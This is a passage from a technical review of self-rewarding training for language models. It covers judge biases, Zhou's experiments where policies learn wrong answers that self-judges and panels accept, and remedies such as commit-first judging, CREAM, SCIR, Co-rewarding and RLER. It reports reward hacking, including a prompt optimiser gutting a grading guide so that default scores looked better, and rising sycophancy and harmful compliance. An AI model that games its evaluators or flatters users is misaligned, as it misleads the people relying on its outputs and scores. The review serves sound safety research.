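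Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no relation between answer length and verdict in 21 judges, with correlations of about 0.01 or less. The old assumption that model judges favour long answers is therefore out of date for many of them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that several newer reward models overcorrect, penalising length so much that they can score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

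If a length bias remains, the model learns to exploit it during training. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company that trained its own model using an outside reward model that favoured long answers. After DPO, the average answer to a set of difficult prompts had grown from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. With GRPO, the policy learned to add its own questions and answer those too. A similar preference may have helped lengthen the answers in Yuan and colleagues' runs.

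### Position

An answer's position is never a valid reason to prefer it. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests of the 2026 judges, swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than asking again in the same order would. For the two older judges, swapping changed 37 and 21 more.

Small models, which most self-rewarding experiments use, have a stronger position bias. When Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the two positions almost equally often. Qwen's judgments were also very consistent when it reread the same pair, so averaging repeated judgments in one order would barely reduce its bias.

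Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a small position bias in that study, but when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second answer in 794 of the 795 cases where it kept choosing the same position after a swap. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. Answers from the same policy often are, and increasingly so if they become more alike. Asking in both orders and averaging the results removes the bias but requires twice as many comparisons.

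### Plausible wording

Clear and confident wording deserves some credit when the score measures an answer's helpfulness, but it causes errors when the score is supposed to measure correctness.

Lukassen and colleagues used answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and they also added invented citations. Many judges were then less likely to choose the altered answer, even when it was the better one. Tone and citations affected the 2026 judges about as much as the older ones, although position bias had almost disappeared in the 2026 judges. Part of this effect could be sound judgment, because an emotional rewrite may make an explanation harder to follow and an implausible citation is a reasonable cause for doubt.

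The same tests covered eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each option instead of writing a verdict. With several kinds of cue, the typical model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts. Counting changed verdicts would miss these shifts, but they would still affect a policy trained with the probability as its reward.

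*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes judges of code that gave too much credit for tidy structure, good names and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the program runs. To improve one judge, a second model rewrote its instructions but left its parameters unchanged. At one point the second model replaced the whole grading guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced no valid scores, and the software filled in a 3 for everything. This fault in the measurement lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, because 3 was close to the typical human score.

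### Growth of the bias over rounds

Early evidence that repeated self-evaluation enlarges bias comes from *self-refinement*, in which a model criticises and rewrites a text without further training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edit 23 college application essays over five rounds, with the same model as author and judge. The scores GPT-3.5 gave rose well above those of human readers, whose ratings fell in the last round. The gap was smaller for GPT-4.

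The conversation shared by author and judge seems to have inflated GPT-3.5's scores by leading both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. A fixed bias toward its own text does not explain the inflation, because the same model's scores stayed close to the human ones when it graded each essay without seeing the earlier rounds. The gap between model and human scores also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. Yuan and colleagues' judge reads each answer in a fresh prompt, which removes the shared conversation as a source of bias, although judge and policy still share parameters.

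*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that models' bias in judging their own answers grew over ten rounds of refinement in translation, text generation and mathematics. On a 25-point translation scale, GPT-4 rated its own translations 8.1 points higher than a human rater did at the start and 14.6 points higher at the end, while the human's scores did not measurably improve. The human check was small, with one rater and 50 examples per model at each stage.

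Some of this growth would occur even with an unbiased judge. The procedure accepted a rewrite only if its score went up, which selects rewrites that the judge happened to overrate. If rewriting never changed the true quality and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten scores would overstate the quality by 1.54 on average. The same effect should appear when a model picks the best of several candidates, where Xu and colleagues also found that the bias grew with the number of candidates.

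Evidence from repeated training is more mixed. Position bias grew in both earlier experiments that measured it in a self-judge during training, the one with the meta-judge and the one on moral dilemmas. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studied a different loop, in which developers retrained a separate reward model on new comparisons each round. An undesirable habit spread to nearly all answers in the early rounds, but its growth slowed in the fourth and fifth. By then, both answers in most new pairs had the habit, so the comparisons no longer rewarded it. The policy's win rate also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

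### Rising acceptance at constant accuracy

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether training on self-judgments enlarges the errors in those judgments. In each round, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K problems and judged each answer without a reference solution. Zhou then used DPO to train the model on pairs of an accepted and a rejected answer. To keep accuracy low, Zhou required the model to answer in a short fixed format that left little room for reasoning. Zhou compared the model's final answers on 1,319 test problems with the known solutions, which neither the judge nor the training used.

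After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. These are averages over three runs.

The gap between acceptance and accuracy follows from the judge's two error rates. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, FPR the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR the share of correct answers that it rejects. The share of all answers that it accepts is then

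$$p=a\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})+(1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

$$p-a=(1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}-a\,\mathrm{FNR}$$

The gap between the share of answers the judge accepts and the share that are correct grows when the judge accepts wrong answers and shrinks when it rejects correct ones. Before training, 79.1% of answers were wrong. The judge accepted 65.1% of these and rejected 3.6% of the correct ones, so the gap was $0.791\times0.651-0.209\times0.036$, or 51 percentage points. In the run for which Zhou reports detailed rates, the judge accepted 90.6% of wrong answers after training, which raised the gap to about 72 points. The gap after training averaged 73.5 points over the three runs.

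The judge's Youden's index, its acceptance rate for correct answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones, was 0.31 before training. If the judge's error rates had stayed fixed, training with a positive index should have raised accuracy. But the index fell to 0.06 as the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted.

On a subset of 128 problems, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards, so the changes in the judge during training don't explain the result. The newly accepted errors were shorter on average, with tidy working and wrong arithmetic.

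Zhou also ran the same training with a reward for matching the known answer. This raised accuracy by about three percentage points and left the gap almost unchanged, so DPO alone does not cause the inflation. The small gain also shows how little the policy could improve in the restricted format, even with a perfect reward.

The effect does not always occur. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose clearly in three runs and did not rise in two others. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the five runs.

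### Where there is room for hacking

Since acceptance cannot exceed 100%, the gap is at most $1-a$. This bound holds for every judge, so no experiment could contradict it, although Zhou presents it as falsifiable and as an explanation of which settings are exposed to reward hacking. Even a perfect judge satisfies it, with a gap of zero at any accuracy. The bound limits how much reward hacking is possible but does not predict that any will occur.

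| Setting | Accuracy before training | Room for a gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, short format | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, short format | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, with long reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | Not reported |

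When the policy could reason at length, the gap was small, mainly because few answers were wrong. The judge still accepted over half of the wrong answers. This result comes from a single run on a harder variant of GSM8K.

Zhou also proposes a risk score, the initial false-positive rate multiplied by the share of wrong answers. The score accounts for the judge's quality, so it can predict more than the bound does, but it fails across the four sizes of Qwen3 that Zhou tested. The 8B model had the lowest risk score, at 0.30, but the second-largest gap after training. Its judge was the strictest at the start, yet the policy learned to get 93% of its wrong answers accepted.

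Low accuracy also occurs without an artificial format. A 1.7B Qwen3 model that reasoned freely solved about 30% of recent programming problems. As a judge, before any training, it accepted 44.5% of its own wrong programs. When Zhou let the judge pick the best of 16 programs for each problem, the gap between its acceptance rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The policy had not changed, so choosing the answers the judge preferred was enough to exploit it.

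### Errors that other judges accept too

If the policy had only learned its own judge's quirks, a different model would catch the errors. Zhou therefore gave the 4B policy's answers to judges that were not used in training. A strict panel accepted an answer only if Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B all accepted it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
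| Qwen3 4B, the self-judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Strict panel of three families | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The errors transferred to every judge, though much less to Llama than to Gemma. If the three panel members made independent mistakes, all three would accept only 47% of the wrong answers after training. They actually accept more than that, and the panel catches barely more errors than Llama alone.

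When the panel's verdict was used as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A 14B Qwen judge outside the panel also accepted more of them, 85% compared with 56%. Zhou proves that no voting rule of the usual kind, where an extra vote in favour never hurts an answer, can reject the most plausible errors if all the judges respond to the same signal of plausibility. The proof depends heavily on that assumption, so a judge that responded to something else, such as the output of a program, could still catch errors that the others miss.

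### Committing to an answer first

Zhou tested a remedy that requires the judge to write down its own final answer before giving a verdict, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two match. With this requirement, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers. When it was instead told to solve the problem itself and to reject answers when uncertain, it accepted 71.9%. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases.

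These two figures come from a subset of 128 problems, where 1.2% is about one wrong answer. But when the judge solved all 1,319 test problems without seeing the policy's answers, it also accepted only about 1% of the wrong answers, and 97% of the correct ones.

A simple argument gives an upper limit. If the judge solves a problem independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes exactly the same mistake. That cannot happen more often than it makes mistakes at all:

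$$\mathrm{FPR}\le 1-\text{the judge's own accuracy}$$

The judge solved about 93% of these problems, so an independent judge could accept at most 7% of wrong answers. Under the weaker instruction it accepted 71.9%, which shows that it was not really checking answers against its own solution, even though the prompt asked for one. Wahi found something similar with code-quality judges. Wahi rewrote the grading guide six times, but the rewrites stopped helping, and the only reliable gain came from fixing the order in which the judge wrote its output.

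When this check was used as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. It therefore prevented reward hacking, but the policy's accuracy at arithmetic stayed flat.

The low error rate also depends on the judge's unusual advantage over the policy. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the policy, which started from the same model, solved about 20% in its restricted format. If both could reason equally well, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the check would reward agreement between two samples. In the earlier example, a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time, the correct answer 30% and another wrong answer 10%. If the judge draws its own answer from the same distribution, it accepts 53% of wrong answers and only 30% of correct ones. Training would then reinforce the most common wrong answer, much as a majority vote would. Zhou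 acknowledges that the remedy assumes largely independent errors.

Answering first doesn't help a judge that can't solve the task. On the programming problems, committing to a solution first cut the 8B judge's gap from 38 to 23 points when it chose among 16 programs, but the 1.7B judge's gap rose from 59 to 64 points.

The method also needs a final answer that a program can compare. This rules out open-ended writing, since two good essays or two sound pieces of advice will not match word for word. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to grading criteria or program tests, but did not try this. Criteria written in advance might stop the judge from adapting its standards to each answer, but they would still reflect its own idea of a good answer.

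### Flattery and safety

Few studies have measured how self-reward affects honesty or safety, and most evidence on *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, comes from other kinds of training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the growth of sycophancy to human preference data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed open models through each stage of training and found that most of it arises before preference training, during pre-training and imitation of example answers. If the second paper is right, a model may already favour sycophantic answers when it starts training on its own judgments, even if no human has rewarded them.

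The closest test of self-reward is *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, by Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute. They trained open models to misbehave in a known way, then applied seven methods that use a model's own outputs as training data. To measure sycophancy, they tested whether the model would confirm a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

Their self-rewarding method is a loose version of the loop. The model wrote one answer per prompt, scored it from 0 to 5, and then trained on the answer with the score written in front. The training did not teach it to prefer high-scoring answers. This method raised sycophancy by an average of 6.0 percentage points. Training on the model's own answers without scores or selection lowered it by 0.7 points, which suggests that the scoring contributed to the increase.

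Across the methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base Llama 3.1 models but hardly changed in the versions already trained to follow instructions. Selecting answers with an outside reward model also increased sycophancy, so the problem isn't specific to self-reward.

Other kinds of misbehaviour mostly became rarer. Cheating on tests declined in 63% of runs, and broad misconduct resulting from training on narrow harmful advice declined in 72%. Africa and Mani suggest that cheating takes many forms and is easily disrupted, while flattery follows a stable pattern that self-training preserves.

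Compliance with harmful requests increased in 489 of 494 runs, from an average score of 0.003 to 0.113. The average covers several methods, so it does not show the effect of self-reward alone. The increase is consistent with the earlier finding that small models refused fewer harmful requests after training on self-generated problems.

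## Using agreement between evaluations to filter errors

A judge's scores alone don't show which of its verdicts are wrong, but comparing them with another evaluation can help. Agreement is evidence that a verdict is correct only if the two evaluations don't share their mistakes, because evaluations that make mistakes independently rarely make the same one.

Suppose two evaluations each pick the better of two answers 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of pairs and both are wrong on 9%. The table compares this case with evaluations that share some or all of their errors.

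| Errors of the two evaluations | Pairs on which they agree | Correct verdicts among those |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 84% |
| One copies the other half the time | 79% | 75% |
| Identical | 100% | 70% |

In this example, the evaluations that agree most often make the worst filter. A high rate of agreement is therefore not reassuring in itself.

Independent votes also help only if each vote accepts less than half of the wrong answers. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) proves that a majority vote then lets through fewer wrong answers than a single vote. If each vote accepts more than half, adding votes lets more wrong answers through. The self-judge in Zhou's experiment accepted 65% of wrong answers before training, and a majority of three independent votes with that error rate would accept 72%.

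Real judges are not independent either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges from five model families on items where every answer had failed, so any favourable verdict was a mistake. On a test of instruction following, the judges' agreement was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tended to pass the same failed items, and a majority vote cannot remove such errors.

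### Comparing successive rounds

The cheapest comparison for a self-judge is with its own earlier version. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, tried this on Llama models of about 7 billion parameters, which were too weak to grade answers well in writing. They used the reward implied by DPO instead, the quantity $h(y)$ from the first section, which measures how much more likely training has made an answer. Each round works as follows:

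1. The model writes five answers to each prompt.
2. The current model and the previous round's model each rank the answers by their implied rewards.
3. A *consistency rate* $C$ gives the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts.
4. DPO trains on the current model's best and worst answers, giving weight $C$ to its preference and weight $1-C$ to the reverse.

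$$L=C\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-C)\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so it always rewards more confidence. The softened loss is lowest when the model prefers $y_w$ with probability $C$, the consistency rate, so a rate of 0.73 gives a target probability of 73%.

$C$ is a single number for the whole dataset, so a pair on which the two models disagree gets the same weight as one on which they agree. CREAM therefore lowers the model's confidence in all its labels without filtering out the bad ones, although the paper describes the method as learning from the consistent pairs.

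The table gives average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and school mathematics after two rounds.

| Training | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-reward | 80.2% | 49.4% |
| Plain self-rewarding with the implied reward | 80.7% | 40.1% |
| Softening by a fixed amount, chosen by hand | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| CREAM | 83.4% | 50.5% |
| Outside reward model, helped by known answers | 82.1% | 59.3% |

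On Llama 2, softening the labels by a fixed amount prevented almost all the damage. Measuring agreement added only half a point there, compared with two points on Llama 3. The method therefore helped the weaker model mainly by keeping it from relying too much on poor labels, rather than by supplying good ones.

CREAM reduces the harm from near-ties and from preferences that change between rounds, but it doesn't remove any bias that both versions of the model share. By the last round, successive Llama 3 models ordered 92% of pairs the same way, while ranking accuracy stayed at or below 70%. If both figures applied to the same pairs, the two models would have been wrong together on at least 22% of them.

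The 39% consistency reported for plain self-rewarding in the earlier comparison is doubtful. It comes from an average Kendall correlation of −0.22, but the paper gives an average Spearman correlation of +0.36 for the same rankings. With five answers and no ties, those two averages cannot both be correct.

A more independent comparison helped the weaker model. Replacing the previous model with the outside reward model in step 2 raised Llama 2's average after one round from 48.8% to 50.2%, but hardly changed Llama 3's. Using the previous model takes fewer resources, since it requires only a stored copy and another scoring pass over existing answers.

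### Two evaluations inside one model

A model trained with DPO can evaluate an answer in two ways, by writing a judgment or through the implied reward computed from its probabilities. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that in plain self-rewarding training of Mistral 7B, the two methods disagreed on about half of all pairs, the rate expected by chance.

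Self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR) adds a loss that moves each evaluation towards the other whenever the other's confidence is above 70%. The loss also pushes both away from 50%, since two evaluations that always gave 50% would agree perfectly without showing which answer is better. Unlike CREAM, SCIR then discards the pairs on which the two evaluations disagree and runs DPO only on the rest.

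After three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. Plain self-rewarding with written judgments ended where it started, at 10.7%, and training with an outside reward model reached 15.9%. The GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers more often, but the model's accuracy on GSM8K math problems stayed at about 36%.

The comparison also favours SCIR in other ways. SCIR chose new labels at every training step, whereas the other methods labelled their pairs once per round. It also averaged its judgements over four prompts, which covered two wordings and both orders of the answers, and corrected for length. In a test of the last round, the full method gained 6.4 points, compared with 4.2 without the consistency loss and 3.9 without the filter. Both parts helped, but more than half of the gain remained when either one was removed.

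SCIR removes verdicts that depend on the form of the evaluation, such as a preference that appears only in the written judgment. On an outside test for reward models, verdicts that both evaluations agreed on were more accurate than either evaluation's verdicts alone, as expected from the independence argument. However, the accuracies come from different subsets of the test, because the researchers left out pairs for which a method gave no usable verdict.

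The method can't remove a bias that affects both evaluations, such as a shared preference for long answers. Its consistency loss also makes agreement weaker evidence of correctness, because if one evaluation learns to copy the other, they agree more often without being right more often. This had not ruined the filter after three rounds, since accuracy on agreed pairs still rose for the instruction-tuned Mistral model. At each training step, the judge must read every pair four times, and the method must also compute the probabilities needed for the implied reward.

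### Rephrased questions and a slower teacher

For questions with short answers, a model's answers can also be compared with the majority answer to a reworded version of the question. In one version of the method in *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the model answers a question and a rephrased copy several times each, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other.

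Suppose one wording of the pen problem leads mostly to the wrong answer, 8, and another leads mostly to the correct one, 9. Swapping the labels rewards 9 on the first wording but 8 on the second. The number of wrong labels stays the same, but the two updates now oppose each other, so the model is less likely to settle on an answer that depends on wording.

If both wordings lead to 8, the swap changes nothing. A model can also still collapse into answering 1 to every problem, because that answer earns full reward on both wordings. The researchers argue only that a second wording makes such shortcuts harder to reach.

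Another version of Co-rewarding takes the labels from a *teacher*, a copy of the policy that changes more slowly. After each step, the teacher's parameters move a little towards the policy's:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{teacher}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{teacher}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{policy}}$$

With $\alpha=0.99$, half of a lasting change in the policy reaches the teacher after 69 steps. This delay prevents a brief fluctuation in the policy from immediately determining its next reward. The model's initial errors remain, and drift that lasts long enough still reaches the teacher. In Co-rewarding, the teacher changes more slowly as training proceeds, so late drift has less effect.

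The table shows accuracy after training Qwen3-8B-Base on the MATH collection.

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |
| Majority vote | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
| Rephrased questions | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| Slower teacher | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |
| Both combined | 81.4% | 91.0% | 54.1% | 13.3% |

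Zhang and colleagues emphasise that Co-rewarding beat ground-truth rewards on GSM8K. But before training, the model scored only 28% on these school-level problems and 72% on the harder MATH-500, which suggests that much of the GSM8K gain came from learning the expected answer format. Ground-truth rewards did better on the other three tests, and on AIME 2024 every version of Co-rewarding did slightly worse than plain voting. The more convincing benefit is stability, because the training curves did not show the collapse seen with simpler self-rewards.

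Rephrasing requires a reliable rewrite of every question, and the model has to answer both wordings. The teacher has to produce its own set of answers, but it replaces the reference model already kept in memory for a KL penalty.

### Pooling answers from several policies

RLER, the method that Tan and colleagues built after measuring the noise, coupling and skew of self-rewards, compares different policies. In the main experiment, two copies of one model each write eight answers to every question. Each copy trains on a different half of the questions, so the two gradually become less alike. RLER then combines their answers in three ways:

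- **Pooled labels.** The most frequent of the 16 answers becomes the label, so one policy's favourite no longer decides its own reward.
- **Mixed rewards.** RLER combines the majority-vote reward (hard) with the frequency reward described earlier (soft), computing both from the pool: $r=\alpha\,r_{\mathrm{hard}}+(1-\alpha)\,r_{\mathrm{soft}}$, where $\alpha$ rises with the pool's confidence in the label.
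- **Selection by disagreement.** RLER keeps fewer of the answers that match the label when the policies are unsure of it. It keeps most of the less common answers, up to a limit, in case one of them is correct.

After training, the researchers merge the policies' parameters into a single model, so using the result costs no more than using one policy.

Suppose the correct answer is 9. The first policy answers 8 five times and 9 three times, while the second answers 8 twice and 9 six times. A majority vote over the first policy's answers alone would reward 8, but a vote over all sixteen answers would reward 9, by nine votes to seven.

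The table compares RLER with the best competing self-reward. The competition figures are averages over six tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The arithmetic figures come from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose best result used four policies.

| Training | Competition mathematics | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 41.5% |
| Best other self-reward | 35.3% | 60.4% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 71.5% |
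| Ground-truth reward | 38.9% | 93.2% |

Tan and colleagues report that, on competition mathematics, RLER improves on the best self-rewarding method by 6.2% and comes within 3.6% of ground-truth training. These figures are relative. In percentage points, the gain is 2.2 and the gap is 1.4.

RLER achieved 89% of the improvement from ground-truth rewards on competition mathematics but only 58% on arithmetic, where it remained 21.7 points behind. The arithmetic result is probably the better guide to what the reward contributed, because the researchers generated those problems themselves to exclude memorised answers, and random rewards did not improve the model on them. Other studies found that random rewards can raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores considerably.

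Pooling accounts for most of the arithmetic gain. A single policy's majority vote reached 57.4%, and a pooled vote reached 67.6%. Mixed rewards raised this to 69.6% and selection to 71.5%. Outside mathematics, the advantage was small. On a broad knowledge test, RLER scored 55.1%, Co-rewarding scored 54.8%, and training with reference answers scored 56.4%.

RLER mainly removes errors specific to one policy and weakens the reward for uncertain majorities. It doesn't fully prevent the loss of variety that sharpening causes. With eight attempts at each competition problem, the original model found a correct answer 54.8% of the time, compared with 52.8% after RLER. Two policies need about twice the memory of one, but the number of sampled answers stays the same. The updates take slightly less computation because RLER trains on only some of those answers.

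### Why pooled answers help and pooled verdicts can fail

Zhou's experiment seems to contradict RLER. A policy trained on the joint verdict of three judges learned to produce wrong answers that all three accepted, and Youden's index for the panel fell from 0.36 to 0.06.

The likely explanation is that in RLER every policy solves the problem itself and only the final answers count, while in Zhou's panel all the judges read the same candidate. One feature of that candidate's text, such as tidy working, can mislead all the judges at once, and a policy can learn to write text with that feature. In RLER, one policy's tidy working does not change the answers that the other policies produce.

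Answers can also differ in more ways than verdicts can. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers, a particular wrong answer has a 30% chance of passing. If a model instead solves the problem itself and makes mistakes 30% of the time, spread evenly over ten wrong answers, it matches that particular answer only 3% of the time.

The two experiments used different tasks, models and answer formats, so comparing them can't establish the explanation. Zhou's test, in which the judge committed to its own answer first, is better evidence. The judge accepted almost no wrong answers even when it could see the candidate answer, which suggests that producing an answer independently matters more than hiding the candidate answer.

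### When all the models share a wrong belief

Independent solving protects against persuasive text, but not against a mistake that every solver makes. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tested this on a task the judge could not solve. Having the judge commit to an answer first made the outcome worse in both runs. In one run, the optimised answers ended up exactly as correct as the judge's own answer, which suggests that the process had converged on it.

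RLER has the same weakness. Suppose the correct answer is 9, but both policies answer 8 five times and 9 three times. The pool then contains ten wrong answers and six correct ones, so RLER rewards 8, as either policy would have done alone. Mixing in the soft reward doesn't change this, because GRPO rescales any two reward levels to the same advantages. Leaving aside RLER's adjustment for token-level confidence, selection keeps five of the wrong answers and five of the correct ones, which halves the total push towards 8 but does not reverse it.

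Tan and colleagues found a similar partial correction on questions where the pooled majority was wrong. Selection reduced the average reward error on these questions from 65.5% to 50.5%. But RLER still trained on an average of 11.3 of the 16 answers to each question, almost as many as the 12.0 it used when the majority was right. Disagreement between the policies was evidently not reliable enough to skip most of the questions with a wrong majority.

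The policies also did not become very independent. They began as identical copies, and the pooled majority was initially only 0.5 percentage points more accurate than a single policy's majority. The advantage grew to 4.9 points 40% of the way through training, then fell to 2.1 by the end. Training different copies on different questions creates some useful variety, but both copies inherit the original model's beliefs and keep learning from the same pooled labels.

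### Consistency as an aim of training

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should pursue consistency as an aim in its own right, not just as a way to find better labels. Their best argument is that some failures are visible only when answers are compared. If a model tells one user that a claim is true and another that it is false, depending on what each already believes, both replies may look reasonable when read alone. Comparing them exposes the flattery, even if no one knows whether the claim is true.

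They express this as a function $\phi$ that scores the answers to related questions together. It can be 0 when the answers are consistent and −1 when they are not. One of their proposals adds it to an ordinary training objective $\mathcal{L}$, with a strength $\lambda$:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)\big]$$

The same form covers paraphrases, logical implications and a model's descriptions of its own behaviour. For example, a model that accurately predicted when it would refuse a request would be easier to audit. The form also covers training a model on its own judgments, which Pres and colleagues note relies on good answers being easier to recognise than to produce.

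When a model contradicts itself, at least one of its answers is wrong, but consistent answers can also be wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, each worded two ways. It is right both times on 60, wrong both times on 20, and contradicts itself on the other 20, so its accuracy is 70%. Training that removes only the contradictions would leave the 20 consistent mistakes in place, and accuracy could end up anywhere between 60% and 80%, depending on which answers the model settles on.

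Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained only for consistency could avoid contradictions by becoming uselessly cautious, or could follow a coherent but unsafe policy. They therefore suggest also training for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model can move from its starting point. Training for helpfulness adds information about which answers are good if the reward comes from outside the model, while the limit only preserves more of what the model already does.

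According to Africa and Mani, if a model's higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, selecting the highest-scoring of several raises the rate of misalignment, and selecting from more candidates raises it further. For example, if 30% of answers flatter the user and the score always ranks those highest, the top answer of three is flattering 66% of the time. If the score always ranks them lowest, the figure is 3%. In their experiments, though, selection explained only part of the changes, and training on the model's own outputs without selection accounted for much of the decline in other kinds of misconduct.

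Their results on sycophancy challenge the case for consistency. Two of the seven methods train a model to answer a question containing the user's opinion as it would without the opinion, which is the kind of consistency Pres and colleagues recommend for reducing sycophancy. Yet with every method, sycophancy rose in more runs than it fell. This shows that training for consistency can increase sycophancy, though the result may not carry over to ordinary models because these models had first learned to confirm users' answers.

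## Comparison with rewards from outside the model

On mathematics problems, training on known answers usually produces a better model than training on the model's own votes. The advantage of a frozen reward model or a separate AI judge is less certain, because a policy can learn to exploit a scorer's errors even if the two share no parameters. Outside evidence is useful mainly because its errors don't necessarily favor the answers the policy already tends to give. A self-rewarding loop may need only a little of this evidence.

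### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Comparing two runs isolates the effect of the reward's source only if both use the same starting model, prompts, update rule, and number of sampled answers and updates, and if the final test uses an evaluator that neither run trained on. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar design for testing changes to an improvement procedure, with paired continuations, equal budgets, and a separate count of total resource use. That count matters here because a vote requires extra samples, a judge requires extra reading, and an answer key requires human work before training starts.

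Published comparisons often change several things at once. *ACE-RL* (2025) reports that a 4B-parameter Qwen3 model scored 81.8 on a writing test after training on its own reward and 79.7 after training with an 8B judge. The self-reward was based on checking answers against a list of constraints, while the 8B judge used ordinary grading. Ordinary grading with a 4B judge gave 78.2, so most of the self-reward's lead probably came from the grading method. When both judges used constraint checking, a 1.5B policy scored higher with the 8B judge (75.7) than with the 4B judge (71.3).

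The choice of checkpoint also matters, because self-rewarding runs often peak and then collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* aims to report the best checkpoint of each run. On that basis, training with majority votes raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average over six mathematics tests from 14.7% to 32.0%, while training with known answers raised it to 41.1%. The gap would probably have been wider at the end of training. Choosing the best checkpoint also requires known answers, so a score chosen this way involves some external supervision.

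A comparison also needs more than one base model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), long training on votes or self-certainty eventually failed for every model except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which specialises in mathematics. Testing only that model would have made self-reward look stable.

### Where outside rewards get their errors

The table compares the four main kinds of outside reward.

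| Reward | Main sources of error | What happens as the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model trained on human preferences | Annotators' mistakes and tastes; too few comparisons; unfamiliar kinds of answer | The model stays the same, but its errors can grow as answers move away from its training data |
| Separate AI judge | The judge's biases; problems it cannot solve; text that misleads it | The judge stays the same, but the policy can learn what misleads it |
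| Known answers | Wrong entries in the key; correct answers that the program fails to match; correct answers reached by bad reasoning | The errors stay on the same questions, but the policy can learn the wrong entries |
| Execution or proof checking | Missing tests; a formal statement that differs from the intended problem | The program stays the same, but the policy may find the gaps |

A fixed program gives the same result for the same answer, but the share of wrong answers it accepts can still change, as the earlier experiments with faulty checkers showed.

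Suppose a frozen judge accepts 5% of ordinary wrong answers and 90% of wrong answers with a misleading feature. If 1% of the policy's wrong answers have the feature, the judge's false-positive rate is 5.9%. If training raises that share to 50%, the rate becomes 47.5%, although the judge has not changed.

Under self-reward, the scoring rule changes as the policy trains. Freezing the scorer prevents this, but the policy can still learn to exploit the scorer's existing weaknesses.

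### Over-optimising a frozen reward model

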